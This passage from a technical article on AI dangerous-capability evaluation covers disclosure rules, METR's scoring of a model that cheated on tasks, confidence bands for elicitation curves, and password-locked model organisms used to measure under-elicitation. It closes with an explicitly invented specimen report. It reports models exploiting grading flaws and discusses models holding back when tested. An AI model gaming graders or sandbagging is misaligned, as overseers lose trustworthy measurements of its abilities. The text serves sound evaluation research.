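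The public may learn much less than the AI Office. Developers only have to publish a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The summary must describe the results at a high level, and it could do so without mentioning fine-tuning.

### What developers have disclosed

McCaslin and colleagues observed in 2025 that developers' reports often omitted basic details of method. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures about that year's models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the Code's requirements. The disclosures include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and success rates over five attempts in weapons-related tests. These details help support a budget claim about computing power at test time, but readers can't use them to judge how hard anyone tried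 to fine-tune the model.

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss disclosed far more about fine-tuning, including methods the researchers hadn't tried. But under STREAM, details in a separate paper count only if the model report repeats them, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place.

Some details could help an attacker. STREAM lets developers withhold these from the public if they show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. For elicitation, the statement would be most useful if the body judged whether the developer's effort matched the attacker's, not just whether the developer had supplied the details.

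### Three answers for one model

METR (2026) reported several treatments of the same data side by side when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It measured the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It does not measure how long the model can keep running. The model cheated in some attempts, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored them.

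| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. The middle interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. If METR had published only its standard result, whose interval ends at 40 hours, readers might have ruled out 71 hours.

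METR knows which attempts it classified as cheating, so the open question here is how to score them, not how strong the elicitation was. Suppose the model in our example cheated on 10 of its 40 solved tasks. Its score is then 30/200 = 15% if cheating counts as failure, 30/190 ≈ 16% if those attempts are discarded, and 40/200 = 20% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the model would have solved between 15% and 20% of these 200 tasks, because each of the 10 attempts would have either failed or succeeded. Discarding them assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when a task is too hard.

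All three scores could still understate the target capability if elicitation was weak, so an evaluator who doesn't know *e* needs to allow for understatement under each scoring rule.

### Drawing a curve with a confidence band

When a report gives scores at several budgets, readers look at the whole curve and then choose the budget that interests them. Separate 95% intervals don't account for that choice. In the running example, with a fresh set of 200 tasks at each of four budgets, all four intervals would contain their true scores in only about 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of studies. A 95% confidence band is a set of intervals that all contain their true scores in 95% of studies.

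A simple way to get one is to divide the 5% chance of error equally among the four budgets. Each budget then gets a 98.75% interval, which uses 2.50 standard errors in the Wilson formula instead of 1.96.

| Training examples | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved, out of 200 | 25 | 35 | 39 | 40 |
| Separate 95% intervals | 8.6–17.8% | 12.9–23.4% | 14.6–25.5% | 15.0–26.1% |
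| Band for all four | 7.8–19.5% | 11.8–25.2% | 13.5–27.4% | 13.9–27.9% |

The band is only slightly wider than the separate intervals. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, prove that readers can use the band to choose a budget by any rule, even after seeing it. A budget can be the best only if its upper end reaches the highest lower end. Here the highest lower end is 13.9%, and all four upper ends exceed it, so the band doesn't establish that 800 examples work better than 100. If one model's lower end is above another's upper end at the same budget, the first model is better at that budget, unless one of the bands is wrong.

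The band applies only to the budgets tested, unless more training never lowers the true success rate. In that case, the band also gives limits for the budgets in between, such as 11.8% to 27.4% for 300 examples, and for budgets above 800 examples, where the lower limit stays at 13.9% and the upper limit is 100%.

In Sarkar and Baichoo's experiments, the budget is the number of answers a model generates per question. A scoring program picks the best answer, and the curve shows how often that answer is correct. They tested bands from the bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty by resampling the data. A nominal 95% band missed part of the true curve in 58 of 925 runs, a fairly small error given that a correct band would be expected to miss in about 46. Reliable bands can require many answers, though. For 100 questions and budgets of up to 64 answers, a standard design needed 192,000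 answers to get within about 3 percentage points of the true curve at every budget, and their improved method needed 79,133.

Much of the reduction comes from treating the benchmark as a fixed list of tasks. Suppose the model in our example always solves the same 40 of the 200 tasks and never solves the others. Repeating the test would give 40 every time, so its success rate on this list is exactly 20%. If the claim is about other tasks of the same kind, the interval is still 15% to 26%, because another list might have contained more tasks that the model can solve. A report therefore has to state whether its interval applies only to the listed tasks or also to others of the same kind, which claims about dangerous skills nearly always include.

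The band in the table also leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs. Two runs with the same number of examples can produce different models, depending on settings such as the learning rate. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) constructs confidence bands for tuning curves, which plot the best score found against the number of settings tried. These bands cover the whole curve at once, make no assumption about how the scores are distributed, and have exact coverage even with few runs.

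To see how such a curve works, suppose the settings are random and *F*(*y*) is the share of runs that score at most *y*. The best of *k* runs scores at most *y* with probability *F*(*y*)^*k*, so the median best score is the value of *y* at which

*F*(*y*) = 0.5^(1/*k*).

For *k* = 5, 87% of single runs don't exceed this score. The probability that all *n* of the evaluator's runs fall below the attacker's median best score from *k* attempts is 0.5^(*n*/*k*). With 20 runs, this probability is 6% if the attacker makes 5 attempts and 76% if the attacker makes 50. An evaluator who wants to use their highest score as a 95% upper limit on this median needs at least 4.3 runs for each of the attacker's attempts. Even then, the limit applies only to an attacker who chooses settings the same way the evaluator does.

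### One score against a threshold of 45%

The next table lists the conclusion from the 40 solved tasks under each treatment, and whether it puts the model below a danger threshold of 45%. An experiment on model organisms measured *e* as 0.80, with a standard error of 0.10.

| Treatment | What it assumes about *e* | θ | Below 45%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-found score, checked on new tasks | nothing | at least 15% | not shown |
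| Naive interval | exactly 1 | 15–26% | yes |
| Measured *e* treated as exact | exactly 0.80 | 19–33% | yes |
| Profile likelihood, measured *e* | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 17–36% | yes |
| Averaging over *e*, uniform prior on θ | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 18–38% | yes |
| Berger and Boos's method | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 15–49% | not shown |
| Worst-case bound, floor of 0.5 | between 0.5 and 1 | 15–52% | not shown |
| Worst-case bound or profile, unmeasured *e* | between 0 and 1 | 15–100% | not shown |

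(The quick formula for the profile interval gives 16% to 34%, which leads to the same decision.)

Both the naive and profile intervals lie below 45%, but only the profile interval allows for incomplete elicitation. *W* is about 8.8 at 45%, above the 99% threshold of 6.63, so even a 99% interval would exclude 45%. This conclusion depends on the organism study, because the profile interval would have extended above 45% if the study had given 0.67 instead of 0.80.

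Berger and Boos's more cautious method uses the same measurement and doesn't exclude the 45% threshold, but modestly better evidence would. The upper end of its range would fall to about 44% if the evaluator reduced the standard error of *e* from 0.10 to 0.08, or if the model again solved 20% of tasks on a 500-task test. If the evaluator assumed a floor of 0.5 instead of measuring *e*, they would need about 1,100 tasks at the same score to bring the upper end down to 45%.

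Four of the treatments would clear the model, so a developer who chose among them after seeing the score could reach almost any decision. The evaluator should choose the treatment and threshold before the test. STREAM requires developers to disclose whether they set their thresholds before or after the test. The evaluator should also decide in advance whether to retest a model that fails, and use stricter intervals if so, since each retest is another chance to pass by luck.

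Whichever treatment the evaluator chooses, the report should also give the lowest *e* at which the model stays below the threshold, here 0.58, for readers who doubt the organism study.

### Matching the treatment to the claim

To support a claim of demonstrated ability, the report only needs to describe the setup and give the score on fresh tasks, with its interval of 15% to 26%.

A claim about a named actor needs the elicitation curve, its band and a description of the actor. This description can be as specific as the one the EU Code uses for protecting models against theft, which is an attacker comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months, up to 1 million euros and major existing infrastructure. An evaluator could describe a misuse actor similarly and add the number of training examples the actor could collect.

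For an actor with 800 examples and no more skill than the evaluator, the band for the success rate is 14% to 28%. The evaluator can conclude that this rate is below 45% without measuring *e*, provided that the model isn't underperforming only for the evaluator. If the actor can make many more fine-tuning runs, the evaluator should also report the tuning curve.

Excluding a dangerous level for everyone is the most demanding claim. It requires a range for *e*, evidence for that range, and an upper limit calculated from the range. A worst-case bound suits this claim better than the profile because the evaluator can explain which values of *e* it covers, and its coverage doesn't depend on a large-sample approximation. The profile is still worth reporting because it shows which capabilities fit the evidence best. If nobody has measured *e* and there are no good grounds for a floor, the report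 should conclude that the test can't exclude the level.

A developer who can't rule out a capability level for everyone may still be able to rule it out for a named actor. Reporting that easier claim instead is legitimate only if the decision concerns such actors. It may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers and is available only to vetted customers. Once the weights are public, the developer can't choose who fine-tunes them, so the claim is too narrow.

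### A specimen report

The following report is invented, but its figures come from the running example. It tests the claim that nobody using at most 800 training examples could get the model to solve 45% of the tasks. *e* is the performance the evaluators reached divided by the best performance possible within that limit.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With at most 800 training examples, no method would get the model to solve 45% or more of tasks like those in the test. |
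| Decision rule | Before testing, the team decided to accept the claim only if the 95% interval for θ from Berger and Boos's method ended below 45%. |
| Model | The release candidate, after extra training to remove refusals. It refused none of the test tasks. |
| Methods tried | Prompting, a scaffold with a command line, supervised fine-tuning with 20 combinations of settings, and reinforcement learning. The team used practice tasks to choose one supervised version for each budget, then tested each version once on 200 new tasks. It did not try merging the model with others or giving it specialised software. |
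| Budget | Up to 800 worked solutions, 3,000 GPU-hours, and four engineers for 20 business days. |
| Curve | The model solved 25, 35, 39 and 40 of 200 tasks after training on 100, 200, 400 and 800 examples. The 95% band is 8–19%, 12–25%, 13–27% and 14–28%. The team did not test larger budgets. |
| Scoring | At the largest budget, the model exploited a flaw in the grading program on three tasks, which the team counted as failures. Counting them as successes would raise the upper end of the final interval from 49% to 52%. |
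| Range for *e* | 0.54 to 1, a 99% confidence set based on an estimate of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.10. The team measured this by running the same fine-tuning on similar models with three kinds of password lock. None of those models had extra training to resist elicitation. |
| Result | θ is between 15% and 49%, so the team does not accept the claim. Profile likelihood gives 17% to 36% from the same evidence. The model is below 45% if *e* is at least 0.58. |
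| What would overturn the interval | A method within the 800-example limit that solves at least 112 of 200 new tasks; a model organism that resembles this model more closely and on which the same fine-tuning reaches less than 54% of the known ability; or evidence that the model recognised the test and held back. |
| What could support the claim | A better measurement of *e* with a standard error of 0.08 or less, if the estimate stays at 0.80, or a preplanned test of at least 500 new tasks on which the model again solves 20%. |
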